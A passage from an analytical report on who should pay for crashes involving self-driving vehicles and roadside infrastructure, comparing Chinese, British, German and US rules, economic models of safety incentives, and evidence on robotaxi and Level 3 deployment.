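On 18 November the funding bill was still pending. Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that campaigners wanted the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections, to abandon it. Rick Larsen, likely to chair the transportation committee, replied that he would not start from scratch. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the SELF DRIVE Act does not pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it.

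### China: local rules that name the payer

Chinese local rules come closer to naming a single payer. Under Shenzhen's regulations, in force since August 2022, if the vehicle is legally responsible for a crash, the driver pays. If a fully autonomous vehicle has no driver, its owner or manager pays. Whoever pays can then claim from the manufacturer or seller if a defect in the vehicle caused the harm. That clause doesn't cover defects in roadside sensors, so for those the payer would have to rely on general law.

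The rules for driverless vehicles in Shanghai's Pudong New Area, which took effect in February 2023, require the company that operates the vehicle to pay first. It can then recover from the system's developer, the vehicle's manufacturer, equipment suppliers and others responsible. These could include a company that supplied faulty roadside equipment, though the rule does not specifically mention the roadside.

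Under national guidance issued in November 2023 for a pilot programme, the organisation using the vehicle pays the vehicle's share of the damages and can then recover from others at fault, including providers of infrastructure and equipment. This is the clearest link between paying first and recovering from roadside providers in any of these countries, but it applies only to the pilot. A 2021 draft revision of the national Road Traffic Safety Law was less specific, calling for the authorities to determine the responsibility of the driver and of the automated system's developer.

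| Place | Who pays the victim first | Claim against the roadside afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Vehicle's insurer | Possible if the victim could have claimed |
| Germany | Keeper, through its insurer | Possible under general negligence, product or public liability law |
| United States | Depends on the state and the lawsuit | Limited by state rules on shares, immunity and caps |
| Pudong, Shanghai | Company operating the vehicle | Possible against responsible equipment suppliers |
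| China's national pilot | Organisation using the vehicle | Expressly includes infrastructure and equipment providers at fault |

### The argument that robotaxi companies should always pay

Some proposals would make the technology company pay first. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* proposes that a company claiming its driving system is safe must accept all liability for incidents under the system's control, and can settle with its suppliers later. State motor vehicle departments would make this a condition of a permit, so that a company could not avoid it through the fine print in its customer contracts.

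Changing Lanes argues that the condition would also help regulators judge safety. A company that trusts its system should be willing to pay for its crashes, and even a regulator without engineering expertise could recognise a refusal as a warning. Texas could try this soon, since its permit system, which took full effect in May 2026, requires insurance, a recording device and a plan for emergency services, but does not require companies to accept liability. According to Changing Lanes, the state's motor vehicle department could add the condition without new legislation.

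However, willingness to pay alone is a poor test of safety. A rich company can accept the risk more easily than a start-up with equally safe cars. A reckless company with few assets might also accept it, because it could go bankrupt after a serious crash and leave the victim with nothing. The permit would also need to require enough insurance.

The wording would also need work. If a human driver hits a stationary robotaxi from behind, the robotaxi was under its system's control, but few people would want its operator to pay for everything. The British requirement that the self-driving vehicle at least partly caused the accident would exclude many such cases.

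Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor argued in 2012 that strict liability for manufacturers could make small companies uninsurable and protect the large ones. Changing Lanes replies that people feared the same for adaptive cruise control in 1993, and that this fear did not come true over the next 25 years. It adds that insurers can price a duty fixed in advance more easily than an unpredictable verdict like the one in Benavides. This second reply is only partly convincing, because a permit condition settles who pays, but a jury would still set the amount and could add punitive damages, which were most of the Benavides award.

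### Manufacturer funds and no-fault compensation

The American tort scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin went further in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2019. They proposed "manufacturer enterprise responsibility", under which makers of highly automated vehicles would finance a fund to compensate people for injuries arising from the vehicles' operation. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and the fund would replace ordinary lawsuits against the manufacturers. The scheme would begin only when about a quarter of the vehicles on the road were highly automated, because until then most crashes would still involve human drivers.

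Enterprise liability means that a business pays for the injuries its activity typically causes, as one of its operating costs. A manufacturer would pay for the van crash because a self-driving car was involved, even if nobody could explain the software's mistake. This avoids much of the argument over causes, but it is almost the opposite of IEA because it returns liability for perception and decisions to the manufacturer, wherever the equipment is.

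A general no-fault fund can compensate injured people without singling out manufacturers to pay. New Zealand has had one for accidental injuries since 1974. A public body pays for treatment and up to 80 percent of lost earnings, and the injured person usually gives up the right to sue for compensatory damages. Levies on vehicle owners, fuel and earnings help fund the scheme. The man in the van would not have to prove who was to blame, but he might receive much less than the $5 million a court would have awarded.

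Such a fund could cover crashes caused by a bad road or a missing message as easily as those caused by a car. It would also protect victims if a roadside operator went bankrupt. But a roadside company that neglected its sensors would pay no more than a careful one unless the fund charged careless operators higher levies or had a right of recourse against them.

### Objections to making one party pay

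Any party that pays first may end up paying for failures it couldn't prevent. If half the blame for the van crash belongs to the roadside company and the road authority, and neither reimburses the first payer, that party bears twice its share. Across many crashes, this could cause over-deterrence, where liability discourages a useful activity more than the harm justifies. A robotaxi company might raise fares or avoid a district with badly maintained roads, even if its cars were safer there than human drivers.

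Making the insurer pay first also treats similar accidents differently. An English driver who has an accident because of a sudden, unforeseeable mechanical failure is usually not negligent, so the victim may get nothing. If a self-driving car has the same failure, its insurer must pay. This helps victims of self-driving cars, but the owners of these cars pay for protection that owners of ordinary cars don't have to provide.

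The scheme is weakest when the first payer tries to recover from a public body, because the immunity, caps and narrow duties that limit a victim's claim against a road authority would usually limit the first payer's claim too. The first payer could refuse to operate on the road but usually has no power to repair it.

A recourse claim can cost too much to prove, even when the other side is a company that can pay. If the roadside operator owes $30,000 for a minor crash and the expert evidence costs $40,000, the insurer that paid first will drop the claim. Many small losses would then stay with the first payer, however blame was divided.

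These objections concern parties that can spread their losses through prices and premiums, while the main objection to splitting liability concerns an injured person, who usually can't. Making one party pay first is therefore the better arrangement, as long as that party has enough insurance and a workable claim against the others.

### One payer for the victim, component shares behind it

The two schemes can operate together because they govern different payments. The law can make the car's insurer pay the man in the van, and the companies can then divide that cost among themselves by component share. A manufacturer in an IEA corridor could still be responsible only for the drive-by-wire share, unless the law also made it guarantee the other companies' shares.

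Suppose the car has kept its own radar and the companies have agreed to divide losses by Shapley value. In the earlier example with a radar that often detects vehicles too late, the roadside pack's share was 75 percent and the radar's was 25 percent. After paying $5 million, the insurer would recover $3.75 million from the roadside operator and $1.25 million from the manufacturer. The victim would not be involved in this calculation.

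If the roadside operator had only $2 million of insurance and no other assets, there would be a $1.75 million shortfall. The companies need to agree in advance whether the car's insurer or the manufacturer covers it. Their agreement could also require each company to carry enough insurance before connecting to the corridor, which would be easier than collecting from a bankrupt company later. It could also require everyone to preserve data after a crash and submit disputes to an arbitrator.

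The companies could settle small crashes in bulk, without paying experts to examine each one. If insurers paid out $50 million in a year, then under the 2018 paper's invented fault probabilities the manufacturer would contribute about $5 million, the roadside operator $10 million and the decision company $35 million. The shares would need regular revision based on real failure records, or a company whose equipment had become unreliable would keep paying its old share.

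A private agreement cannot remove a road authority's immunity. Unless a legislature waived that immunity, the insurer would have to include the authority's unpaid share in the premium for cars using that road.

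## How a split of liability changes what each party spends on safety

The larger the share of a crash's cost a company has to pay, the more it gains by preventing the crash. A carmaker and a roadside operator could agree on a split that looks fair after a crash but gives both too little reason to prevent the next one.

### The cheapest way to avoid a crash

Economists often start from the principle that liability should fall on the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider". The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If that party bears the loss, it will buy each precaution that costs less than it saves in damages.

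Suppose a manufacturer can improve its radar for $6,000 per car, which cuts the chance of a $1 million crash over the car's life by one percentage point. The expected saving is:

0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

If a safety improvement costs $6,000 and prevents $10,000 in crash losses, a manufacturer that bears the whole loss buys it and gains $4,000. A manufacturer that bears half the loss would save only $5,000, so it doesn't buy the improvement. The improvement saves the manufacturer money only if it bears more than 60 percent of the loss.

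The cheapest avoider may be hard to identify, because a better roadside sensor might prevent the same crashes. Suppose the sensor costs $400,000 and protects every self-driving car that regularly uses the corridor. If there are 100 such cars, it costs $4,000 per car and the roadside company is the cheapest avoider, but if there are only 50, it costs $8,000 per car and the manufacturer is. The cheapest avoider changes at about 67 cars, so a law that places liability on the right party when the corridor opens could be placing it on the wrong one a few years later. If both parties were fully liable, they might buy both precautions, even though the second would prevent no additional crashes.

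Contracts can correct a wrong choice if there are few companies. A single manufacturer liable for all 100 cars would pay for the $400,000 sensor because it would save $1 million. But if ten manufacturers had ten cars each, each would save only $100,000, so none would pay for the sensor alone. Each would also have a reason to wait for the others to pay.

Splitting liability by component, as IEA does, creates a different problem because each company gains little by protecting the car against another company's faults. Suppose failures of the roadside pack create a 2 percent chance of a $1 million crash, and a $6,000 backup radar on the car would halve it. The radar would reduce expected crash losses by $10,000, but all of that saving would go to the roadside operator. Each company still has a strong incentive to fix faults that cause crashes on their own, and such crashes make up most accidents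 in the 2018 example.

The manufacturer could even end up worse off. In the crashes that still happened, both the pack and the radar would have failed, so under the equal-split blame rule the manufacturer would owe half the damages, or $5,000 on average. That liability would come on top of the $6,000 it had spent to make the car safer. The main legal incentive to install the radar is the risk that a court would treat its absence as a design defect.

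### How a negligence standard restores the incentive

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the radar improvement lowers the chance of a crash from 3 percent to 2 percent, and courts consider a manufacturer careless if it skips the improvement. The table gives the manufacturer's expected cost per car, including the $6,000 if it buys the improvement.

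| Rule | Without the improvement | With the improvement | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays the whole loss | $30,000 | $26,000 | Yes |
| Always pays half the loss | $15,000 | $16,000 | No |
| Pays the whole loss, but only if careless | $30,000 | $6,000 | Yes |
| Pays half the loss, but only if careless | $15,000 | $6,000 | Yes |

With a fixed half share, the manufacturer pays half the loss from crashes that the improvement fails to prevent, whereas under the negligence rule it pays nothing for those crashes once it has taken reasonable care. This saving makes the improvement worth buying even if a careless manufacturer would owe only half the loss, perhaps because the roadside company was careless too. A court can therefore get the shares somewhat wrong without removing the manufacturer's incentive to buy the improvement.

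The court has less room for error in setting the standard. If it doesn't require the improvement, the manufacturer can skip it and pay no damages. If the court also requires a second radar that costs $12,000 and lowers the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, the manufacturer will buy that too. The second radar prevents only $10,000 in expected harm, but a manufacturer without it would face $20,000 in expected damages.

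To set the standard correctly, the court has to know what the precaution costs, how much it reduces the chance of a crash, how much harm a crash does, and what the other party was doing. If roadside sensors already detect most stalled vehicles, the better radar might reduce the risk by only 0.3 points and be worth only $3,000. A reasonable manufacturer could then leave it out, although the same car might be badly designed for a road without sensors.

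Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, made the general argument with a model in which an injurer and a victim each decide how much care to take. The aim is to minimise the expected harm from accidents plus the cost of both parties' care. The injurer takes no care if it never pays for the harm, but if it always pays, the victim takes no care and the injurer spends more than it would if both were careful. A negligence standard set at the ideal level of care solves both problems, because the injurer meets the standard to avoid liability and the victim, who bears the remaining losses, has a reason to be careful too.

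The same reasoning applies if the other party is a roadside company instead of the victim. If the manufacturer always pays for all the damage, the roadside company has no financial reason to maintain its sensors.

Talley adds that courts cannot sensibly judge a driving algorithm's care in the moment before a crash, so they have to judge its design. In the model, the software avoids every accident in situations its designers anticipated and behaves unpredictably in all others, so care means covering more situations. Real driving software can handle some situations that nobody planned for and fail in some that its designers tested, so the ideal standard is harder to find than in the model.

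A pure negligence rule also leaves the victim with the loss when everybody has been careful. In the radar example, there is still a 2 percent chance of a $1 million crash even when everybody takes care. An insurer-first law avoids leaving that loss with the victim.

*When Engineering Meets Economics*, by Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, describes two other solutions from recent economic theory. Guerra and colleagues would make the manufacturer pay when everyone else had taken due care. Shavell proposed making the owner of a self-driving car pay the state, instead of the victim, for every accident involving the car. Under this "double liability", several parties can each face the full loss. If a manufacturer and a roadside company each had to pay the state $1 million for the same crash, the manufacturer would save the full $10,000 by improving its radar. But the state would collect $2 million for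 a $1 million loss, and victims would need their own insurance. Di and colleagues consider Shavell's rule somewhat unrealistic.

Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020) doubt that dividing liability exactly is worth the litigation it requires, and recommend that Europe take a risk-management approach instead. They also argue that liability rules influence which driving technology prevails. Splitting liability by component, for example, discourages manufacturers from fitting the backup radar.

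### A model of liability and connectivity

These examples leave out the buyers. If stricter liability makes self-driving cars more expensive, fewer people will buy them, and more people will keep driving themselves. Dawid, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment*, included this effect in a game with three stages:

1. A policymaker chooses the producer's share of the damage from accidents that self-driving cars cause, from zero to all of it. The car's owner is responsible for the rest. The policymaker also chooses how much to spend on V2I connectivity.
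2. The only producer of self-driving cars sets their price and safety level.
3. Each consumer buys either a self-driving car or a human-driven one.

Dawid and colleagues solve the game backwards. They work out what consumers would buy at each price and safety level, then what the producer would choose, and finally which policy is best. The main equations, in words, are:

- **Buyer's benefit** = value of a car − mismatch with the buyer's taste − price − the accident costs the buyer expects to pay
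- **Producer's profit** = cars sold × (price − the producer's expected damages per car) − cost of safety
- **Policymaker's cost** = expected accidents × damage per accident + cost of connectivity

The number of accidents depends on four kinds of encounter, because a self-driving or human-driven car can cause an accident with a car of either type. Connectivity makes accidents between two self-driving cars less likely. On-board safety makes a self-driving car less likely to cause an accident and better at avoiding one that a human driver would otherwise cause.

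In the numerical results, a larger share of liability leads the producer to make safer cars but also lowers the market share of self-driving cars. Whether accidents fall depends on which effect is larger. As an invented example, suppose stricter liability reduces the self-driving share of cars from 50 to 40 percent. A human driver causes an accident in 6 percent of encounters with another human driver and 5.5 percent of encounters with a self-driving car. When two self-driving cars meet, connectivity lowers the risk by two percentage points.

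| Chance that a self-driving car causes an accident on meeting a human-driven one | Accidents per 1,000 encounters before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 4% to 3.5% | 43.8 | 45.6 |
| Falls from 5% to 3.5% | 48.8 | 45.6 |

In the first row, self-driving cars get slightly safer, but accidents increase because more people drive themselves. In the second row, the cars get so much safer that accidents fall despite the lost sales.

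Dawid and colleagues find that the best share of liability for the producer depends on the cost of improving safety. If safety is cheap, the producer already makes very safe cars and more liability adds little, so the best policy gives the producer none. The producer's best share then rises with the cost of safety, reaching full liability when safety is expensive.

More connectivity increases the market share of self-driving cars and reduces accidents, whether safety is cheap or expensive. The producer responds to better connectivity by spending less on on-board safety when safety is cheap and more when it is expensive. A policymaker who equips a road therefore can't assume that manufacturers will keep their cars as safe as before. In the middle range, where the producer's best share of liability is rising, the best level of connectivity rises too, partly to offset the sales lost to liability.

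Making a self-driving car safer can also reduce demand for it. A safer self-driving car avoids some collisions that human drivers would have caused, which makes human-driven cars safer to own as well. Beyond a certain level of safety, this benefit to human-driven cars outweighs the added appeal of the self-driving car. The producer may still invest past that point to reduce the damages it pays.

### What the result depends on

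The results for market share depend on buyers expecting to pay less than the full cost of accidents, for instance because they have insurance or few assets. If they expected to pay all of it, a change in price would cancel out any shift in liability between producer and buyer. In the numerical version, an accident does 12 units of damage, but an owner who is fully liable expects to pay only about 10.7. Moving all the liability to the producer therefore raises the accident cost that producers and buyers take into account by about 12 percent.

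Dawid and colleagues varied five parameters in both directions and checked six findings each time. The findings held in 59 of the 60 checks, though a few of these required a change in the cost of safety. The exception came when buyers saw the two types of car as close substitutes. Stricter producer liability then increased accidents even when safety was expensive, because a small price rise drove away many buyers.

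Other assumptions matter more for policy. The producer has no competitors, the number of cars is fixed, and buyers know exactly how safe each car is. The last assumption supports the case for zero producer liability, because a producer with no liability makes safe cars only if buyers will pay for them. But a robotaxi passenger would not normally owe damages for a crash, and a company that builds and runs its own fleet would bear both the producer's and the owner's share of the liability.

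The model also doesn't divide liability between the vehicle and the road. Messages sent through connectivity are never false, and the policymaker that provides it never pays damages. The result is therefore evidence only about how much liability manufacturers should have, and it leaves open whether a roadside operator should take some of it.

Other models of mixed traffic also have no player representing the road. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) models a lawmaker, a manufacturer and human drivers, and finds that drivers may take less care when they believe the roads have become safer. If human drivers also come to rely on roadside warnings, this effect could reduce the warnings' benefit. *A adaptability mechanisms study of traffic liability-division in autonomous vehicle era* (Li, Shi and He, 2025) examines how to encourage producers to accept liability,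 using a model with four players: the government, an insurer, a producer and a consumer.

### Models with a roadside company

*Economic analysis of vehicle infrastructure cooperation for driving automation* (Vignon, Yin and colleagues, 2022) models a private company that equips roads and a carmaker. The road company decides how much equipment to install, charges drivers by the mile, and also earns money from traffic data. The carmaker decides how much automation to build into its cars and what to charge for it. The two companies choose at the same time, since each needs the other's product.

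The result depends on whether roadside equipment and vehicle automation are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if better roadside equipment makes extra automation in the car less valuable, and complements if it makes that automation more valuable.

| Relationship | Roadside investment without coordination | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Too much | The roadside company competes with the carmaker for drivers' money |
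| Complements | Too little | The roadside company can't be sure that compatible cars will appear |

IEA in its purest form belongs in the second row, because roadside packs are worth little without cars that can use them, and the cars cannot drive themselves without the packs. Vignon and colleagues add that when car and roadside equipment are complements, carmakers tend to put too much equipment in their cars to avoid depending on the road. They would therefore not choose to build a car that can only follow roadside instructions.

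The proposed remedy is a profit-sharing contract. The two companies choose equipment and prices to maximise their combined profit, then divide the gain so that each earns more than it would alone. In the best case, this produces the ideal amount of both kinds of equipment. In a numerical example based partly on US travel data, the car needs less automation as roadside equipment becomes a better substitute for it, because one roadside installation can serve many drivers.

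Vignon and colleagues mention shared liability as a possible advantage of equipped roads, but their model does not include payments for crashes. A contract that shared damages as well as profits might work in a similar way. If the two companies shared every gain and loss, they would buy the $6,000 radar improvement whenever it saved them a combined $10,000, whichever company was legally liable. They would still ignore any losses that fell on the victim or a public body.

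In *Safety, liability, and insurance markets in the age of automated driving*, Vignon and Bahrami (2024) introduce liability by letting customers get accident cover from either the carmaker or the roadside company. The company that provides the cover has a reason to prevent crashes but may have no control over the other company's equipment.

### When the road authority has to pay

A road authority may respond to liability differently from a company, because the money comes from taxpayers. If a court orders an authority to pay $1 million from its $10 million maintenance budget, the authority has 10 percent less for repairs and may cause more crashes. If the money comes from the state's general fund, managers who postponed a needed repair lose nothing. They may still respond to bad publicity or an official investigation, as Caltrans apparently did after the Mountain View crash.

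Sovereign immunity and damages caps weaken the incentive further. A repair that cuts the chance of one person suffering a $5 million injury by one percentage point is worth $50,000. Under the Texas cap of $250,000 per person, it saves the state at most $2,500 in expected damages.

An authority can also avoid liability for roadside sensors by not installing any. Suppose a set of sensor packs costs $60,000 a year and prevents $200,000 of crash losses, but courts make the authority pay $150,000 a year for crashes that the packs should have prevented. Those crashes would have happened without the packs too, so the public still gains $140,000 a year from installing them. But the authority pays $210,000 a year with the packs and nothing without them.

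Doing nothing is often the legally safer choice for a road operator. PIARC, the World Road Association, notes that a claim against an operator for failing to warn drivers of icy roads or poor visibility would normally fail, because courts expect drivers to monitor conditions themselves. An authority can also install equipment and disclaim responsibility for it. A document from MLIT, Japan's transport ministry, concludes that drivers should treat the information from a highway driver-support system as mainly for reference and understand that they remain responsible for driving safely. That approach doesn't work for a self-driving car, which has no driver to take responsibility.

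One option is to let a private company run the equipment and charge a toll. At 5 million trips a year, a toll of 4.2 cents per trip would cover the $210,000. The company could not normally claim immunity, and it would have a reason to install the packs if drivers would pay for them.

However, a company with no competitors on its route might raise the toll to cover its damages. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a similar problem among AI suppliers and finds that making the upstream provider liable can increase or reduce spending on safety, depending on how accidents affect costs. In one case, investment and profits stay the same and the provider just raises the price for firms that use its product. A toll operator would have little reason to prevent crashes if its contract let it add every dollar of damages to the toll. It should have a stronger incentive if the contract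 fixes the toll in advance, because it would then keep whatever it saved by preventing crashes.

Insurance can help an authority with a fixed budget by replacing an unpredictable judgment with a yearly premium. It encourages maintenance only if the premium depends on how well the authority maintains its equipment, or if the authority pays the first part of each claim. An authority with immunity or a low liability cap has less reason to buy insurance, so a legislature might have to require it.

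A service contract can give a company an incentive to keep road sensors working even if no crash occurs. PIARC says contract law usually applies when an authority buys equipment or services for its roads. The authority could pay the company for each hour that the sensors work and deduct money when they don't. If a broken sensor creates a 1 in 20,000 chance per hour of a $1 million crash, the right deduction is $50 an hour. A three-week failure, like the hazard sign's in the stalled-van example, would cost the company $25,200 even if nobody got hurt.

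The authority would have to measure performance accurately and enforce the deductions. A sensor that is switched on but fails to detect vans would count as working unless the contract required regular detection tests. The deductions would not compensate the man in the van, so the company would still need liability insurance.

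## Whether redistributing liability speeds deployment

Gopalswamy and Rathinam proposed IEA mainly because they expected it to bring self-driving vehicles into use sooner. Whether it would do so depends partly on what kind of liability relief manufacturers get. A new rule or contract can make liability clearer, move it to another company, or reduce the total that companies pay.

In an invented example, a self-driving car causes an average of $2,000 in crash damages over its life. The insurer charges another $500 because nobody knows how courts will treat such cars. The IEA row uses the shares of all accidents from the 2018 worked example.

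| Change | Manufacturer pays | Other companies pay | Injured people bear | Charge for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $0 | $0 | $500 |
| Clearer liability | $2,000 | $0 | $0 | Perhaps $100 |
| Liability moved, as under IEA | $200 | $1,800 | $0 | $500 or more |
| Damages cut by 40 percent | $1,200 | $0 | $800 | $500 |

IEA relieves the manufacturer of the most liability, but the buyer may not gain anything. If the roadside operator and the decision company recover their $1,800 through tolls and subscriptions, automated driving costs the buyer as much as before. The charge for uncertainty could rise, because three companies can dispute who is liable for each crash.

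Moving liability could still speed deployment if whoever takes it on can prevent crashes or insure against them more cheaply than carmakers can. It could also help if carmakers fear lawsuits more than the expected cost warrants, for instance because a bad verdict would hurt sales of their ordinary cars.

Britain has had an insurer-first law since 2021, but clear liability rules alone have not been enough to bring fast deployment there. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Baidu, the Chinese company behind the Apollo Go robotaxis, was still testing in London in the third quarter of 2026. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was still preparing to expand there in October. Both companies already ran large services in countries with less settled liability rules. But Britain had not finished its permit system, so its record doesn't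 show how much clear liability would help once companies had permission to operate.

### The argument for IEA and its support

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Fear of liability holds manufacturers back.
2. Splitting liability by component would relieve them.
3. Roadside operators would accept their part of the liability and invest in equipment.
4. Self-driving vehicles would therefore arrive sooner.

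Gopalswamy and Rathinam offer little evidence that fear of liability slows deployment, beyond the observation that carmakers introduce driver assistance cautiously. In their abstract, they say manufacturers' liability is "potentially slowing" adoption, but by the end of the paper they say without qualification that the new division of liability "will accelerate" it. They don't measure either effect.

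Jayaweera and colleagues strengthened Gopalswamy and Rathinam's claim further when they cited it. They wrote that Gopalswamy and Rathinam "show" that redistributing liability will accelerate deployment, and took this as evidence that their own elevated-LiDAR design would do the same. But the IEA paper only argues for this result, and its blame formula has no variable for the number of vehicles sold or the date they go on sale.

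IEA would probably also relieve manufacturers of less than the 90 percent of expected blame that its formula implies, because injured people could often still sue the manufacturer, whatever the companies had agreed among themselves.

### Why a manufacturer might be afraid

In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), Marchant and Bazzi called manufacturers' concern about liability one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment, and they thought the concern was justified.

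They argue mainly that safer cars can lead to more lawsuits against manufacturers. A self-driving car can detect and avoid hazards that a human driver would miss, so after almost any crash someone can argue that the car should have avoided it. For example, ordinary cars might have 100 crashes over a given distance, and their manufacturers might pay for two. If self-driving cars had only 20 crashes over the same distance but their manufacturers paid for 15, manufacturers' costs would rise even though the roads were safer.

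Marchant and Bazzi illustrate this with a 2017 crash in San Francisco, in which a motorcyclist collided with a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Police blamed only the motorcyclist in their report, but he sued and GM settled. Marchant and Bazzi also expect jurors to be harsh on unfamiliar technology and to award more punitive damages. The Benavides verdict fits that prediction, although the case concerned driver assistance rather than a self-driving car.

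Manufacturers therefore have reason to worry about liability. To find out whether that worry has kept vehicles off the road, we need to look at which companies have deployed them.

### Robotaxi companies went ahead without a liability shield

When Marchant and Bazzi wrote, Waymo's paid service ran in a Phoenix suburb, usually with a person in the driver's seat. In February 2026 Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. Sacra, an investor-research firm, reports that by 4 November Waymo was providing over 500,000 trips a week with about 4,000 vehicles. Sacra counts 14 cities and Hong counts 15. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg's estimates for September, which place more than 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix.

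Tesla's service is smaller than Waymo's. In its best week by late October, Tesla drove 558,000 driverless miles, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week from April to June (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). In December, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) put Tesla's fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles. It was unclear whether the 10 million miles in the title included trips with a supervisor on board.

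Baidu had reached 30 cities by October. Its vehicles drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, or roughly 1.6 million miles a week, though that may include driving with staff on board. Pony.ai, another robotaxi company operating mainly in China, had more than 1,000 vehicles by the end of 2025.

| Service | Perception | Who bears liability |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The car's own cameras, radar and LiDAR, with stored maps | Waymo, as legal operator, even where Uber manages the fleet |
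| Tesla robotaxi | The car's own cameras | Tesla has not published details of its commercial insurance |
| Baidu Apollo Go | The car's own sensors, with roadside data in some areas | The operator or user pays first under the Pudong and national-pilot rules |

None of these services needs roadside sensors to perceive traffic, although all of them use mobile networks. Baidu is the most telling example because it has also sold roadside equipment to Chinese cities. In 2021 it demonstrated Apollo Air, in which a car drove using only roadside perception, much as IEA proposed, but it built its commercial fleet around cars with their own sensors.

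Changing Lanes says Waymo accepts liability for its driving system in every market. Waymo therefore bore the liability that IEA was supposed to lift while it grew to half a million trips a week, and Congress has given it no protection from lawsuits.

This is strong evidence that liability does not stop every company, but weaker evidence that it does not stop the traditional carmakers that Gopalswamy and Rathinam had in mind. A fleet operator controls where its cars go and how they are maintained, while a carmaker loses most of that control when it sells a car. Companies that stayed out of the market because of liability also don't appear in any count of rides.

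Waymo's arrangement gives carmakers something like the relief from liability that IEA promised. Jaguar built many of Waymo's cars, and Waymo supplies the perception and decision-making. Jaguar could still face a claim over faulty brakes, but Waymo is responsible for the driving. Moving liability away from the carmaker may well have helped deployment, but Waymo took on both perception and decisions without a roadside operator.

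### What crashes cost beside everything else

A rough calculation shows how large ordinary damages might be for Waymo. Its cars drove 50.7 million miles without a human driver in the second quarter of 2026. Waymo's safety data show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault:

50.7 × 0.67 ≈ 34 injury crashes

If Waymo had paid $1 million for each, the total would have been $34 million. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the following quarter on revenue of $372 million. The $34 million is less than 2 percent of that loss, while a single judgment as large as the $243 million one in Benavides would be about 12 percent. Companies therefore more plausibly fear the rare huge verdict than the steady cost of crashes, and such a verdict would hurt a small company most.

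Cruise's failure suggests that crash liability is not the main obstacle to deployment. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Changing Lanes puts the settlement at $8 million to $12 million and a related state fine at $112,500, compared with operating losses of more than $10 billion over eight years. It argues that Cruise's lack of candour with California's regulator did far more damage than the compensation.

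### Carmakers that retreated from Level 3

The best evidence that fear of liability slows deployment comes from Level 3, where the car drives itself but may ask a person to take over. Greenberg Traurig attributes some carmakers' retreat from Level 3 to liability but doesn't name them. One is probably Audi, which announced a Level 3 traffic-jam system for its A8 in 2017 and gave up on it in 2020, when the legal framework was still unsettled and the trade press reported concern about liability.

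Press reports gave reasons other than liability for later retreats from Level 3 systems. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis had shelved its system because of high costs, technical challenges and doubts about demand. In January 2026, German press reports said Mercedes-Benz would leave its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, out of the revised S-Class because of weak demand and high production costs. These explanations aren't conclusive, since companies may prefer not to admit that they fear lawsuits. GM, by contrast, announced in October 2025 that it planned to offer "eyes-off" driving on a Cadillac in 2028.

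Mercedes-Benz is often cited as a carmaker that accepted liability. In March 2022 its executives told *Road & Track* that the company would take legal responsibility for what the car did while its Drive Pilot system was on. The magazine concluded that drivers were no longer legally liable once they switched the system on, and other outlets repeated this.

Changing Lanes recounts that in September 2023 Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, pointed out that Mercedes-Benz had accepted only product liability for defects, which the law imposes anyway. The company had not agreed to accept liability for careless driving by the system as a human driver would.

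The American subscription terms of March 2024 narrow the promise further:

- The driver remains a "fallback-ready user", responsible at all times for their own actions.
- The customer's insurance pays first.
- The customer waives subrogation, the insurer's right to recover its payment from Mercedes-Benz.
- Disputes go to binding arbitration, and the customer gives up the right to join a class action.
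- Mercedes-Benz limits its liability for every kind of claim, including negligence and strict liability.

An insurer-first scheme needs the insurer to be able to recover its payout from whoever is liable for the crash, and the waiver of subrogation removes that right. Koopman calls the approach a "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish for a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure. The terms don't bind a pedestrian or another driver, who could still sue Mercedes-Benz.

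Mercedes-Benz had thus kept its contractual exposure low, and Drive Pilot still struggled. If the reports about demand and cost are right, shifting more liability to others would not have saved it. Volvo's position on liability also did not determine whether it could sell a self-driving car. In 2015 it promised to accept full liability whenever its cars drove themselves, but ten years later it had no such car on sale.

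### Roadside programmes are slow and mostly public

IEA also needs toll and phone companies to pay for roadside equipment and accept liability for the data it provides. China has come closest to building the equipment on a large scale. In July 2024 five ministries chose 20 cities and groups of cities for pilots of "vehicle-road-cloud integration", in which roadside sensors and cloud computers share information with vehicles. The pilots were to run until 2026.

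Beijing's plan gives an idea of the cost. It budgeted about 9.94 billion yuan to equip some 6,050 intersections over roughly 2,300 square kilometres:

9.94 billion ÷ 6,050 ≈ 1.64 million yuan per intersection, or about $230,000

The budget covers networks and computing as well as poles and cameras, so this figure is an average for the whole system. A private operator would have to recover the cost from users. In the next table, we assume that the equipment lasts five years, a trip passes 20 intersections, and maintenance, interest and liability cost nothing.

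| Paying cars per intersection per day | Charge per intersection | Charge per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 yuan | 360 yuan (about $50) |
| 1,000 | 0.9 yuan | 18 yuan (about $2.50) |

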